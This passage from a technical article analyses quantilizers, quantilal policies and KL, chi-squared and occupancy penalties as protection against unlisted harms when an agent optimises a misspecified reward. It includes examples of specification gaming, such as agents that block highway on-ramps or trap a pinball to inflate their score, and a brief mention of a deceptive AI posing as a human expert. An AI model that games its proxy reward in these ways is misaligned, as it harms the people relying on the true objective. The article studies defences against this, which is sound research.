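$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\ \le\ t\sum_{s,a}\rho_\sigma(s,a)\,c(s,a)\ \le\ t.$$

Now suppose that the condition fails at some pair $(s^*,a^*)$. If the reference policy visits that pair, let $c$ equal $1/\rho_\sigma(s^*,a^*)$ there and zero everywhere else. The reference policy's expected cost is then 1, so $c$ belongs to the set, and the agent's expected cost is the density ratio at that pair, which is greater than $t$. If the reference policy never visits the pair, its expected cost stays at zero whatever the cost there, and a large enough cost raises the agent's expected cost above any limit.

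The opponent therefore does best by putting all the cost where the density ratio is highest, so the support function of $\mathcal{C}_\sigma$ is the largest density ratio. When the reference policy visits every pair, the set is a polytope. Each of its corners, apart from the zero function, puts all the cost on a single pair, so $n$ pairs give $n$ linear constraints. The designer solves the original linear program with an upper limit on each unknown. This problem has a solution for every $t\ge1$, because the reference policy has a ratio of 1 everywhere. It has no solution for $t<1$, because the occupancies of both policies sum to one and the agent can't visit every pair less often than the reference policy does.

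### Quantilizers

In a one-step choice, the best policy under the ratio limit gives the highest-reward action as much probability as the limit allows, $t\,\sigma(a)$, then does the same for the next-best action, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. Any other policy plays some action while a better one is still below its limit, so moving probability to the better action would raise the reward.

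The actions that receive probability this way make up the top $1/t$ of the reference distribution, ranked by reward. The agent plays them in the same proportions as the reference policy, except that the lowest-ranked one may get only part of its share. An agent that samples from the top fraction $q$ of a reference distribution is called a quantilizer, and here $q=1/t$.

| Ratio limit $t$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward |
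|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

At $t=1$ the agent imitates the reference policy. At $t=100$ the limit no longer binds, because C is the rarest action and a policy that always plays C has a ratio of exactly 100.

Jessica Taylor named the quantilizer and presented the main theorems about it at a workshop in 2016. An earlier post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, had proposed comparing a system's behaviour with a "natural" distribution to keep it away from edge cases. Taylor proved three results about one-step choices. First, for every non-negative cost, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the reference distribution. Second, no policy can guarantee a multiple smaller than its largest density ratio relative to the reference distribution.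 Third, among all policies whose largest ratio is at most $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest expected reward. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends these results. According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, sampling from the top 10% of actions has at most ten times the expected cost of following the reference distribution, and sampling from the top 1% has at most a hundred times that cost.

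These multiples are worst cases, and the actual cost depends on what is harmful. The quantilizer at $t=10$ causes ten times the reference policy's harm if only C is harmful, but no harm if only A is.

### Setting the limit

In the example, the best reward is $1+0.13t$ for $t$ up to 10 and $2+0.03t$ for $t$ from 10 to 100. Raising the limit by one unit adds 0.13 to the best reward below 10 but only 0.03 above it, because by then the agent has stopped playing A and can only replace B with C.

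Suppose the designer can measure unlisted harm in the same units as reward, and that this harm averages at most $k$ under the reference policy. The stated reward then overestimates the true reward by an average of at most $k$ for the reference policy and at most $kt$ for the agent, so the agent's guaranteed true reward is its stated reward minus $kt$. If $k$ is above 0.13, imitation has the highest guarantee. If $k$ is between 0.03 and 0.13, the best limit is $t=10$, and below 0.03 it is $t=100$. At $k=0.1$, the guarantees are 1.03 for imitation, 1.3 for $t=10$ and −5 for always playing C.

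With very many actions, $q$ can approach zero, so the penalty $k/q$ can grow without bound. Pure optimisation then has the best guarantee only if the average reward of the top fraction grows faster than $1/q$, which would require a very unusual distribution of rewards.

A designer who also has a nominal cost $\bar c$ can protect against both kinds of ignorance in one constraint. Let the unlisted harm $\varepsilon$ be non-negative and average at most $k$ under the reference policy. The support function is then $k$ times the largest density ratio, and the linear program needs one extra unknown, $\tau$, to stand for that ratio:

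$$\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\bar c(s,a)+k\tau\le D,\qquad \rho(s,a)\le\tau\,\rho_\sigma(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

With the original budget of 0.5 and $k=0.01$, the best policy plays C about 18% of the time and B the rest, and earns 2.55. Its nominal cost is 0.318, and the remaining 0.182 is a reserve for harms that nobody has listed. Without that reserve, the same budget allowed the agent to play C all the time.

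### Quantilal policies

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to MDPs. In Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, the reward $r(s)$ depends only on the state, and so does the unknown penalty $P(s)\ge0$, whose expectation under the reference policy is at most 1. The designer sets a price $\eta$ on the penalty, which does the job that $k$ did above. Write $\rho(s)$ for the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$, whatever it does there. By the same proof as for pairs, the worst penalty sits entirely on the state with the highest ratio, so the agent maximises

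$$\sum_s\rho(s)\,r(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{\rho(s)}{\rho_\sigma(s)}.$$

A policy that achieves the maximum is called quantilal. Penalizing the ratio gives the same trade-off between reward and guaranteed cost as limiting it, just as a Lagrange multiplier gives the same trade-off as a cost limit in an ordinary CMDP.

Penalties on states cover fewer harms than costs on state-action pairs, because they limit where the agent spends its time but not what it does there. The three-action example has only one state, so every policy has a ratio of 1 and the agent would always play C. To protect against harmful actions, a designer has to include the last action in the state or apply the ratio limit to state-action pairs.

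There is always a stationary quantilal policy, for the same reason as under the earlier robust budgets. It may have to randomise, and it can depend on the starting distribution, which affects which state has the highest ratio. Quantilal policies may keep changing as the discount factor approaches 1, whereas in an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy remains optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. With a fixed stationary reference policy, the guaranteed value of quantilal policies still converges.

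Kosoy had first given an algorithm that approximates a quantilal policy to any accuracy in polynomial time. The exact version is a linear program. Its unknowns are $\rho(s,a)$ and a number $v$, the guaranteed value:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho\ge0,\ v}\quad & v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v\le\sum_{s',a}\rho(s',a)\,r(s')-\frac{\eta}{\rho_\sigma(s)}\sum_a\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ with } \rho_\sigma(s)>0,\\
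& \rho(s,a)=0\quad\text{for every other } s,
\end{aligned}
$$

together with the conservation law. Each inequality on $v$ corresponds to one move by the opponent, who puts the entire penalty on state $s$. The program has one unknown per state-action pair plus one more, so its size grows in proportion to the model, and if all the inputs are rational numbers, a polynomial-time solver finds an exact rational solution. Protection against every unlisted penalty on states is therefore not much harder to compute than an ordinary optimal policy.

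In an MDP, a quantilizer can no longer be described as sampling from a top fraction, because the agent can't freely choose what share of its time to spend in each state. For example, an MDP might have three states, an office, a corridor and a vault, with rewards of 1, 0 and 10 per step. The corridor always leads to the vault and is the only way to reach it, and each visit to either lasts one step. The reference policy spends 90% of its time in the office and 5% in each of the other two, measured as long-run rather than discounted shares.

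With a ratio limit of 4, the top quarter of the reference policy's time consists of all its time in the vault and some of its time in the office. Sampling from that quarter would put 20% of the time in the vault, 80% in the office and none in the corridor. No policy can do this, because every step in the vault requires a step in the corridor before it. The best possible policy spends 20% of its time in the vault, 20% in the corridor and 60% in the office, and earns 2.6. It visits the corridor, the lowest-reward state, four times as often as the reference policy does. The linear program finds this policy because it includes the conservation law, which a ranking of states by reward leaves out.

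### When hidden effects can be good

So far the cost has been non-negative, so an unlisted effect could only lower an action's value below its stated reward. Carey drops this assumption and defines an action's true value as its stated reward $U$ plus a hidden reward $I$, which may have either sign. All we know about $I$ is that its average under the reference distribution is at least $-k$. The best guarantee then depends on the range of $I$. In the table, $\mathbb{E}_\sigma$ is the average under the reference distribution and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average under the quantilizer.

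| Possible hidden reward | Best guarantee on true value | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive | $\mathbb{E}_q[U]-k/q$, at the best $q$ | Quantilize |
| Never below $-c$, no upper limit | The larger of $\max U-c$ and $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[U]-k$ | Optimise or imitate |
| No limit in either direction | $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[U]-k$ | Imitate |

If the hidden reward can be positive but never exceeds some $c$, quantilizing is still best, but its guarantee falls by a further $(1/q-1)c$, which is $9c$ for a quantilizer that samples from the top 10%. The guarantee falls because the reference policy may look harmless only because small hidden benefits in most of its actions offset a serious harm in a rare one, and the quantilizer can still sample the harmful action while excluding the beneficial ones.

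When the hidden reward is never below $-c$, an optimiser can lose at most $c$, however rare its preferred action is. In the three-action example, always playing C guarantees $5-c$ and imitation guarantees $1.13-k$, so optimising is better unless $c$ exceeds $3.87+k$. Carey states that no strategy can guarantee more than either of these values. This is too strong, because the two usually differ and an agent can guarantee the larger one by optimising or imitating. In the proof, Carey writes any strategy as a mixture of imitation and something else, and finds a hidden reward under which the strategy's value is at most a weighted average of the two guarantees. This shows only that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger of the two, and the table uses this weaker result.

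If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, even a small departure from the reference policy can be ruinous. The quantilizer at $t=2$ plays C with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01 and A with probability 0.80 instead of 0.90. Suppose C causes a hidden harm of $100M$ and A causes a hidden benefit of $M/0.9$. These cancel exactly under the reference policy, but the quantilizer has a net loss of about $1.11M$, and $M$ can be arbitrarily large.

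An example is a task with large side effects that are as likely to be good as bad. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If many ordinary decisions have remote consequences, some good and some bad, the average may be close to zero while the harm alone is huge. Assuming non-negative costs is easier to defend for a narrow task, where the stated reward already includes most of the good an action can do.

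### Three simulated games

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's reward differs from the true score. A car should reach a finish line quickly but is rewarded for being far to the right. A hopping robot should stay up and move forward but is rewarded for leaning forward. A pinball player is rewarded with the points shown in the game, but the true score deducts points for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known way to pile up points. People had recorded 901, 3,835 and 380 episodes of these tasks, respectively.

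Carey built quantilizers by training a neural network to copy only the top fraction of the recorded episodes, ranked by the agent's reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents earned high rewards but low true scores on all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with a network that copied all the episodes, copying the top 1% was clearly better for the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse for the car and the pinball player. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds for the reinforcement learning agents but not for plain imitation.

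The theory predicts the best results on Pinball, the only one of the three tasks in which the hidden reward is never positive. The disappointing outcome there may be due to a lack of data, since the top 10% of 380 episodes is only 38. Carey notes that the networks see samples from the reference distribution rather than the distribution itself, and that they only approximate the quantilizer. Nothing in the training enforces the ratio limit. The experiments are better evidence of how hard it is to build a quantilizer than of how one would perform. LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* likewise describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

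### A record without disasters

The ratio limit allows the agent an expected cost of up to $t$ times the reference policy's, so it is only useful if the reference policy's expected cost is small. A record with no disasters is not enough to show this. Suppose that each play of C has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs 10,000. The reference policy plays C once in a hundred decisions, so it causes an average of one disaster per 100,000 decisions. A record of 10,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing none. But the reference policy has an expected cost of 0.1 per decision, and always playing C has an expected cost of 10. A designer who takes the record to mean that $k$ is close to zero will choose $t=100$, and the agent will earn 5 per decision at an expected cost of 10.

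The quantilizer guarantee requires a bound only on the average cost under the reference policy, and single actions can cost far more than that. In the comments on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a reader says that the guarantee depends on an upper bound for the hidden cost of each action, and the post's author doubts that useful bounds exist. This overstates what the theorem requires, but the objection is a good one in practice. Without a limit on how bad one event can be, no finite record can establish the average, because a disaster too rare to appear in the record can be costly enough to dominate the average.

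One reply is that a designer may not need to know the average. The number of disasters is itself a non-negative cost, so at $t=2$ the agent causes at most twice as many disasters in expectation as the reference policy, whatever they are and however severe. People who accept the risks of their own behaviour may accept twice those risks in exchange for better results. This argument works for small values of $t$ but is hard to make for $t=100$.

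The reference policy may also be less safe than the people it is meant to represent. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model trained on human text and prompted to act as a good person would. The model could instead produce the actions of someone who merely believes he is good, or of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. Such outputs may be very rare, but a smaller $q$ can make the quantilizer more likely to choose them. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

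A commenter answers that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that optimise freely, not safer than the model they sample from, and that an unsafe reference distribution is a bigger problem than the trade-off between power and safety. Free optimisation is the right comparison for the theorem, which does not guarantee less harm than the reference policy causes. But the designer must still show, without help from the theorem, that the reference policy is safe.

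### Actions nobody has taken

If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, the limit on that pair is zero for every $t$. If the example had a fourth action, with a reward of 8 and no harm, that nobody in the record had taken, no ratio limit would let the agent use it. In an MDP, the limit also rules out any action with some chance, however small, of leading to a state that the reference policy never visits.

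The problem is worse when there are very many actions, because the reference policy's probability for each one approaches zero as their number approaches a continuum. Carey points out that any agent that settles on a single action, including one that maximises a weighted sum of reward and similarity to demonstrations, then has no bound on its losses. Quantilizers avoid this because they spread their choices over a region of actions.

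Excluding untried actions is correct given the set $\mathcal{C}_\sigma$, which allows any amount of harm from actions the reference policy never takes. A designer who finds this too strict must either add knowledge about the cost, which leads to other kinds of limit, or change the reference policy. Giving the new action a 1% share of the reference policy makes it available, but also assumes that its harm is at most $100k$. The old record contains no evidence for this, though supervised trials of the action could provide some.

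The designer could also group actions, treating the new one as a variant of B. This loosens the limit, because the ratio for a group is never higher than the highest ratio inside it. An agent could choose from the group as often as people do while always picking a harmful variant that they avoid. Dividing an action into copies doesn't loosen the limit. If the designer lists C ten times under different names, each copy has a tenth of C's probability under the reference policy, and the limits on the ten copies add up to the old limit on C. By contrast, dividing an action made it easier to meet the cap on total error that Chow and colleagues used for their robots.

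### Rare actions in a finite record

The designer also has to know $\rho_\sigma$, and there is least data on the actions that matter most. C has a probability of 0.01 under the reference policy, so a record of 200 decisions contains it twice on average. In about one in seven such records, C doesn't appear at all, so the agent can't use it. In about another one in seven, it appears at least four times, so its estimated probability is at least 0.02, and a ratio limit of 10 on the estimate allows a true ratio of 20 or more.

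Having many rare actions makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a probability of 0.0001, and the record contains 1,000 decisions. About 900 of the actions never appear, and about 90 appear once, which gives those 90 an estimated probability of 0.001, ten times too high. An agent with a ratio limit of 10 may then take one of them a hundred times as often as the reference policy does.

If the agent can draw fresh samples from the reference policy for each decision, it doesn't need to estimate any probabilities. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a simple method, which is to draw $N$ actions and take the one with the highest reward. The chance that a given action appears among $N$ draws is at most $N$ times its probability, so the density ratio never exceeds $N$. This method gives up some reward relative to the quantilizer. In the three-action example, the best of 10 draws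 earns 1.94 on average, compared with 2.3 for the quantilizer at $t=10$, and the best of 100 earns 3.90, compared with 5. According to the post, such a method probably can't compete with simply using a larger model, because it needs many samples for a modest gain. In an MDP the agent would have to sample whole policies or episodes this way, because ratios at successive steps can multiply.

A designer who has only a fixed record of decisions can use it in place of the reference policy. If the recorded decisions caused average harm of at most $k$, the proof works with the frequencies in the record instead of $\rho_\sigma$, and the guarantee is exact. This requires that an action always does the same harm in the same state. That condition fails when an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, because the recorded harm may be zero while the expected harm of the same decisions is large.

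When the reference policy is an explicit program and the transitions are known, the designer can calculate $\rho_\sigma$ by solving a system of linear equations, but human behaviour is rarely available as a program. A designer who has only counts of observed actions can use a lower confidence bound on each probability in the ratio limit, since an estimate that is too low reduces reward but not safety. For an action that appears twice in 200 decisions, the 95% lower bound is about 0.0018. With $t=10$, the agent could then play C about 1.8% of the time, instead of the 10% that the observed frequency would allow.

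## What different limits on a policy protect against

The ratio limit protects against every non-negative harm whose average under the reference policy is small, including harm that falls entirely on one rare action. A designer may have reason to rule out such an extreme case, for example because no single decision can do more than a certain amount of harm, or because very large harms are much rarer than moderate ones. Each such assumption removes some cost functions from the uncertainty set. The support function of the smaller set gives a different, usually more lenient, measure of how far a policy departs from the reference policy.

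Write $w(s,a)=\rho(s,a)/\rho_\sigma(s,a)$ for the density ratio, and let $\mathbb{E}_\rho$ and $\mathbb{E}_\sigma$ be averages under the agent's policy and the reference policy. If the agent avoids every pair that the reference policy never visits, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[c]=\mathbb{E}_\sigma[w\,c].$$

The agent's expected cost is high when high costs fall on state-action pairs with high density ratios. The assumptions below differ in how much they let an opponent put high costs on those pairs. We compare them using an agent that plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the three-action example. It earns 2.1, and its density ratios are 0.56, 3.33 and 20.

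### Four assumptions and four measures

Suppose first that every cost lies between 0 and $M$. The agent's expected cost exceeds the reference policy's by $\sum(\rho-\rho_\sigma)c$. The opponent maximizes this excess by setting the cost to $M$ wherever the agent's share is above the reference policy's and to 0 elsewhere. The excess is then $M$ times the total variation distance, $\tfrac12\sum|\rho-\rho_\sigma|$, which is the amount of probability the agent has moved. In the example, the agent has moved 0.4 from A to B and C, so its expected cost can exceed the reference policy's by at most $0.4M$.

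Next, suppose that the average squared cost under the reference policy is at most $b^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[w\,c]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\sigma[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\sigma[c^2]}\le b\sqrt{1+\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_\sigma[(w-1)^2].$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. The second step holds because $w$ averages 1 under the reference policy, which gives $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[w^2]=1+\chi^2$. A cost proportional to the density ratio reaches the bound. The set of allowed costs is the non-negative part of an ellipsoid, so its support function is a weighted norm, as it was for the ellipsoids of errors. In the example, $\chi^2$ is 4.28 and the worst expected cost is $2.30b$. With $b=1$, the worst costs of A, B and C are 0.24, 1.45 and 8.71.

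A stronger assumption limits an exponential moment, $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[e^{\beta c}]\le K$, where $\beta$ sets the scale on which a cost counts as large. Because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\beta c-\ln w]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_\rho\!\left[\frac{e^{\beta c}}{w}\right]\le\ln\mathbb{E}_\sigma[e^{\beta c}]\le\ln K.$$

Because the average $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\ln w]$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy from the reference policy, the expected cost is at most $(\mathrm{KL}+\ln K)/\beta$. The cost that reaches this bound is $(\ln w+\ln K)/\beta$. It is negative wherever $Kw$ is below 1, so if costs must be non-negative, the bound is exact only when $K$ is large enough (at least 1.8 in the example). With $\beta=1$ and $K=2$, the worst costs are 0.11, 1.90 and 3.69, and their expected value is 1.36.

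*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves both the chi-squared and the KL inequality to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements.

If the designer assumes only that the cost averages at most 1 under the reference policy, the measure is the largest density ratio, as in the proof for $\mathcal{C}_\sigma$.

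| Assumption about the cost | Measure of departure | Value in the example | Largest expected cost | Cost that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0\le c\le M$ | Total variation | 0.40 | Reference policy's cost $+\,0.40M$ | $M$ where $w>1$, otherwise 0 |
| $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[c^2]\le b^2$ | Chi-squared | 4.28 | $2.30b$ | Proportional to $w$ |
| $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[e^{\beta c}]\le K$ | KL | 0.67 nats | $(0.67+\ln K)/\beta$ | $\ln w$ plus a constant, divided by $\beta$ |
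| $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[c]\le 1$ | Maximum ratio | 20 | 20 | All on the pair with the highest $w$ |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

### What a KL penalty leaves uncovered

The assumptions differ most on rare actions. If all the harm falls on one action that the reference policy takes with probability $p$, a limit of 1 on the average cost allows that action to cost up to $1/p$. A limit of 1 on the average squared cost allows up to $1/\sqrt p$, and a limit of $K=2$ on the exponential moment with $\beta=1$ allows only $\ln(1+1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million action, the maximum costs are 1,000,000, 1,000 and about 13.8. Under the exponential-moment assumption, which the KL bound uses, making an action a thousand times rarer raises its maximum cost by only about 6.9.

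If such a one-in-a-million action is added to the reference policy, we can calculate how often an agent may take it while departing no further from that policy than the example agent does. The other actions keep their relative proportions, since this lets the agent take the rare action as often as possible.

| Limit on departure | Highest probability of the rare action | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
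| Total variation 0.40 | 40% | 400,000 |
| KL 0.67 | 6.6% | 66,000 |
| Chi-squared 4.28 | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| Maximum ratio 20 | 0.002% | 20 |

If the rare action does 1,000,000 units of harm, the reference policy causes an average of 1 unit per decision, while an agent within the KL limit can cause 66,000. A KL penalty therefore does not protect against harms that are very rare under the reference policy but severe enough to matter. The chi-squared limit does better but still allows 2,100 units, because the average square of this harm under the reference policy is a million, far above 1.

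In a one-step choice with a KL penalty of $1/\beta$ per nat, the best policy plays each action with probability proportional to $\sigma(a)e^{\beta r(a)}$. If all the other actions have the same reward, an action that $\sigma$ plays one time in a million takes half the probability once its stated reward is $13.8/\beta$ higher than theirs, and a reward error alone can create that difference. When rewards lie in a known range of width $w$, the density ratio cannot exceed $e^{\beta w}$, but this bound is of little use unless the range is narrow or the penalty is strong. In the three-action example, the agent plays C 32% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 95% of the time with $\beta=2$.

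### A ceiling on the cost

A designer often knows that the reference policy's average harm is small and that no single action can do more than a certain amount of harm. If the costs are scaled so that the average is at most 1 and the ceiling is $M\ge1$, the opponent assigns a cost of $M$ to the pairs with the highest density ratios until the reference policy's average cost reaches 1. (The last pair may get a cost below $M$.) A cost of $M$ on a share $1/M$ of the reference distribution averages 1, so the worst expected cost is the average density ratio over the $1/M$ of the reference distribution where the ratio is highest. In finance, this kind of average over the worst cases is called expected shortfall.

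For the example policy and $M=20$, the relevant share is 5%, made up of the 1% that is C, with a ratio of 20, and 4 percentage points of B, with a ratio of 3.33. The average ratio is 6.67. For $M=5$, the share is 20%, which contains all of C and B and 10 percentage points of A, and the average is 2.78. With no ceiling, the worst case is 20. A ceiling of 100 or more gives the same result, because a cost of 100 on C already accounts for the reference policy's entire average cost. With $M=1$, the ratio is averaged over the whole distribution, which gives 1.

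The total variation bound also applies here, but it is looser because it doesn't account for how little average cost the opponent can allocate. It gives $1+0.4M$, which is 9 for $M=20$ and 3 for $M=5$.

Linear-programming duality writes the worst case as

$$\min_{\theta\ge0}\Big\{\theta+M\sum_{s,a}\max\big(\rho(s,a)-\theta\,\rho_\sigma(s,a),\,0\big)\Big\}.$$

This expression has the same structure as the dual that Chow and colleagues derived for their error budget. Here $\theta$ is the density ratio at which the opponent runs out of cost to assign. The designer can add the expression to the linear program using one extra unknown per state-action pair and one for $\theta$, so the ceiling makes the problem only slightly larger.

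A ceiling on the cost can let a policy earn considerably more reward. With a limit of 10 on the expected cost and no ceiling, the best policy in the three-action example is the quantilizer that earns 2.3. With a ceiling of $M=20$, the best policy earns 2.96 by playing A about 47% of the time, B 5% and C 48%. It keeps A and B in their reference proportions and puts the remaining probability on C, whose density ratio is 48. If the designer has misjudged the ceiling and C can cost 100, the policy's expected cost is 48, almost five times the limit.

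A ceiling on the harm from each decision also makes a record of no harm more informative. If harm per decision never exceeds $M$ and $n$ independent decisions have caused none, the 95% upper confidence limit on average harm per decision is about $3M/n$.

### Regularised policies as robust policies

Practitioners usually subtract a measure of departure from the reward, instead of imposing a limit. This is called regularisation, and its original purposes had little to do with unlisted harms. One common version adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness, so that the agent explores widely before it settles on a policy. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, showed that a very general class of such penalties amounts to protection against errors in the reward. For a convex penalty $\Omega$ with price $\lambda$, their result is

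$$\max_{\rho}\big\{\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]-\lambda\,\Omega(\rho)\big\}=\min_{r'}\Big\{\max_{\rho}\mathbb{E}_\rho[r']+\lambda\,\Omega^*\Big(\frac{r-r'}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

On the right, an opponent replaces the reward $r$ with $r'$ and incurs a penalty $\Omega^*$ for the change. $\Omega^*$ is the convex conjugate of the original penalty $\Omega$, meaning the largest amount by which $\sum\rho\,(r-r')/\lambda$ can exceed $\Omega(\rho)$. The proof writes $\Omega$ as a maximum over reward changes, then uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of the two players. If $\Omega$ is the support function of a set, $\Omega^*$ is zero inside the set and infinite outside it, so the robust problems with fixed sets are special cases. For the entropy bonus, $\Omega^*$ rises exponentially with the reduction in reward.

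Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst reward $r'$. Other policies can be optimal for the same $r'$, so this optimality alone gives limited protection. In a one-step choice with a KL penalty, the worst reward makes every action equally good, so every policy is optimal for it. The protection comes from the mixture of actions, as it does with the least favourable cost in the game against the cost.

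The experiments train agents on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run, with normally distributed noise with a positive mean added to the low rewards. They then test the agents on the original reward. A moderate entropy bonus helped on both tasks, but a large one hurt. The results show some tolerance of a wrong reward, but they do not test the worst case that the theorem covers because the altered rewards were fixed in advance.

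Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, replace the opponent's price with a fixed set. For a KL penalty, the set contains every reward reduction $\Delta$ with

$$\sum_a\sigma(a|s)\,e^{\beta\Delta(s,a)}\le1\quad\text{in every state } s.$$

For any reduction in the set, the policy earns at least its penalised reward. The worst reduction is $\frac1\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\sigma(a|s)}$, as derived above. For the example policy and $\beta=1$, the penalised reward is $2.1-0.67=1.43$. The worst reduction lowers the reward of B by 1.20 and that of C by 3.00 but raises that of A by 0.59.

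When the opponent lowers some rewards it has to raise others, because an exponential moment of at most 1 forces the average reduction under the reference policy to be zero or less. In Brekelmans and colleagues' grid-world example, the opponent lowers the reward for stepping onto the goal and raises the rewards for stepping towards water. But a harm that is never negative can satisfy the condition only if it is zero for every action the reference policy takes. So a designer who wants to cover unlisted harms has to assume some $K$ above 1, which lowers the guarantee by $\ln K/\beta$. With $K=2$ and $\beta=1$, the example policy's guarantee drops from 1.43 to 0.74.

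Two penalties that produce the same policy can also give different guarantees. An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy only by a constant, so the two have the same optimal policy. But Brekelmans and colleagues point out that with the entropy bonus, the worst-case change never lowers any reward. A designer who reads the guarantee from the entropy formula would conclude that the policy is robust only to changes that lower no reward.

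For a broader family of penalties, they find worst-case reductions that grow as a power of the density ratio. When the penalty that matches chi-squared is applied to occupancy measures, the reductions grow linearly, which again agrees with the table.

The condition on $\Delta$ must hold in every state, including states that the reference policy almost never reaches, and a record of human behaviour provides little evidence about those. The alternative is to penalise departures from the reference policy's occupancy measure, which also reflects how often the agent reaches each state.

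### A reward that correlates with the true one

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the stated reward as a whole correlates with the true reward on the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. One of their examples is a simulated road where a few automated cars influence the traffic. Average speed is a sensible stand-in for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But an agent that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

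Let $\phi>0$ be the correlation, and let $g$ be the agent's gain in stated reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the stated reward under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac1\phi\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-\phi^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the two occupancy measures. To prove it, they scale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and subtract $\phi$ times the true reward from the stated one. The difference has mean 0 and variance $1-\phi^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much larger it can be under the agent's policy. This is the second-moment assumption applied to a reward error that may have either sign. In Carey's analysis, such errors left imitation as the only safe strategy when nothing but their average had a limit. Limiting their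 variance makes some departure from the reference policy safe.

In the three-action example, the stated reward has a standard deviation of 0.48 under the reference policy, so the agent's gain of 0.97 is 2.01 standard deviations. The square root of $\chi^2$ is 2.07. If the correlation between the stated and true rewards is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 1.23 of its own standard deviations. This lower bound is positive for any correlation above 0.24.

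It can be tightened by splitting the true reward into a part proportional to the stated reward and a part uncorrelated with it. Only the second part is unknown. The exact worst case is then

$$\phi g-\sqrt{(1-\phi^2)(\chi^2-g^2)},$$

which gives 1.59 in the example instead of 1.23. For a positive $g$, the two expressions are positive for exactly the same correlations, so Laidlaw and colleagues' bound correctly identifies when an improvement is certain but understates its size.

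Improvement can be guaranteed in some problems but not in others. For every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. Like the ratio limit, the bound requires the agent to avoid pairs that the reference policy never visits.

The correlation is hard to verify because it involves the unknown true reward. In the earlier case, where rare disasters give C an expected cost of 10, C's true expected reward is −5 and the correlation between stated and true reward is −0.48. But in a record that contains no disasters, the two rewards appear to match perfectly.

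Laidlaw and colleagues also examine penalties on action probabilities, the usual kind in RLHF. For any penalty based on a standard divergence between a policy's action probabilities and the reference policy's, however scaled, they construct an MDP in which a policy improves the penalised reward but does worse than the reference policy on the true one. Small changes to the actions in each state can add up to a large change in which states the agent reaches. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin at each step takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The problem doesn't arise for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the two kinds of penalty are then equivalent.

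### Chi-squared against KL in experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on five tasks: traffic, glucose, setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, RLHF, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the RLHF task, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one for the stated reward. For the occupancy penalty, they trained a second network to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the density ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher rewards are better, and those for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

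| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
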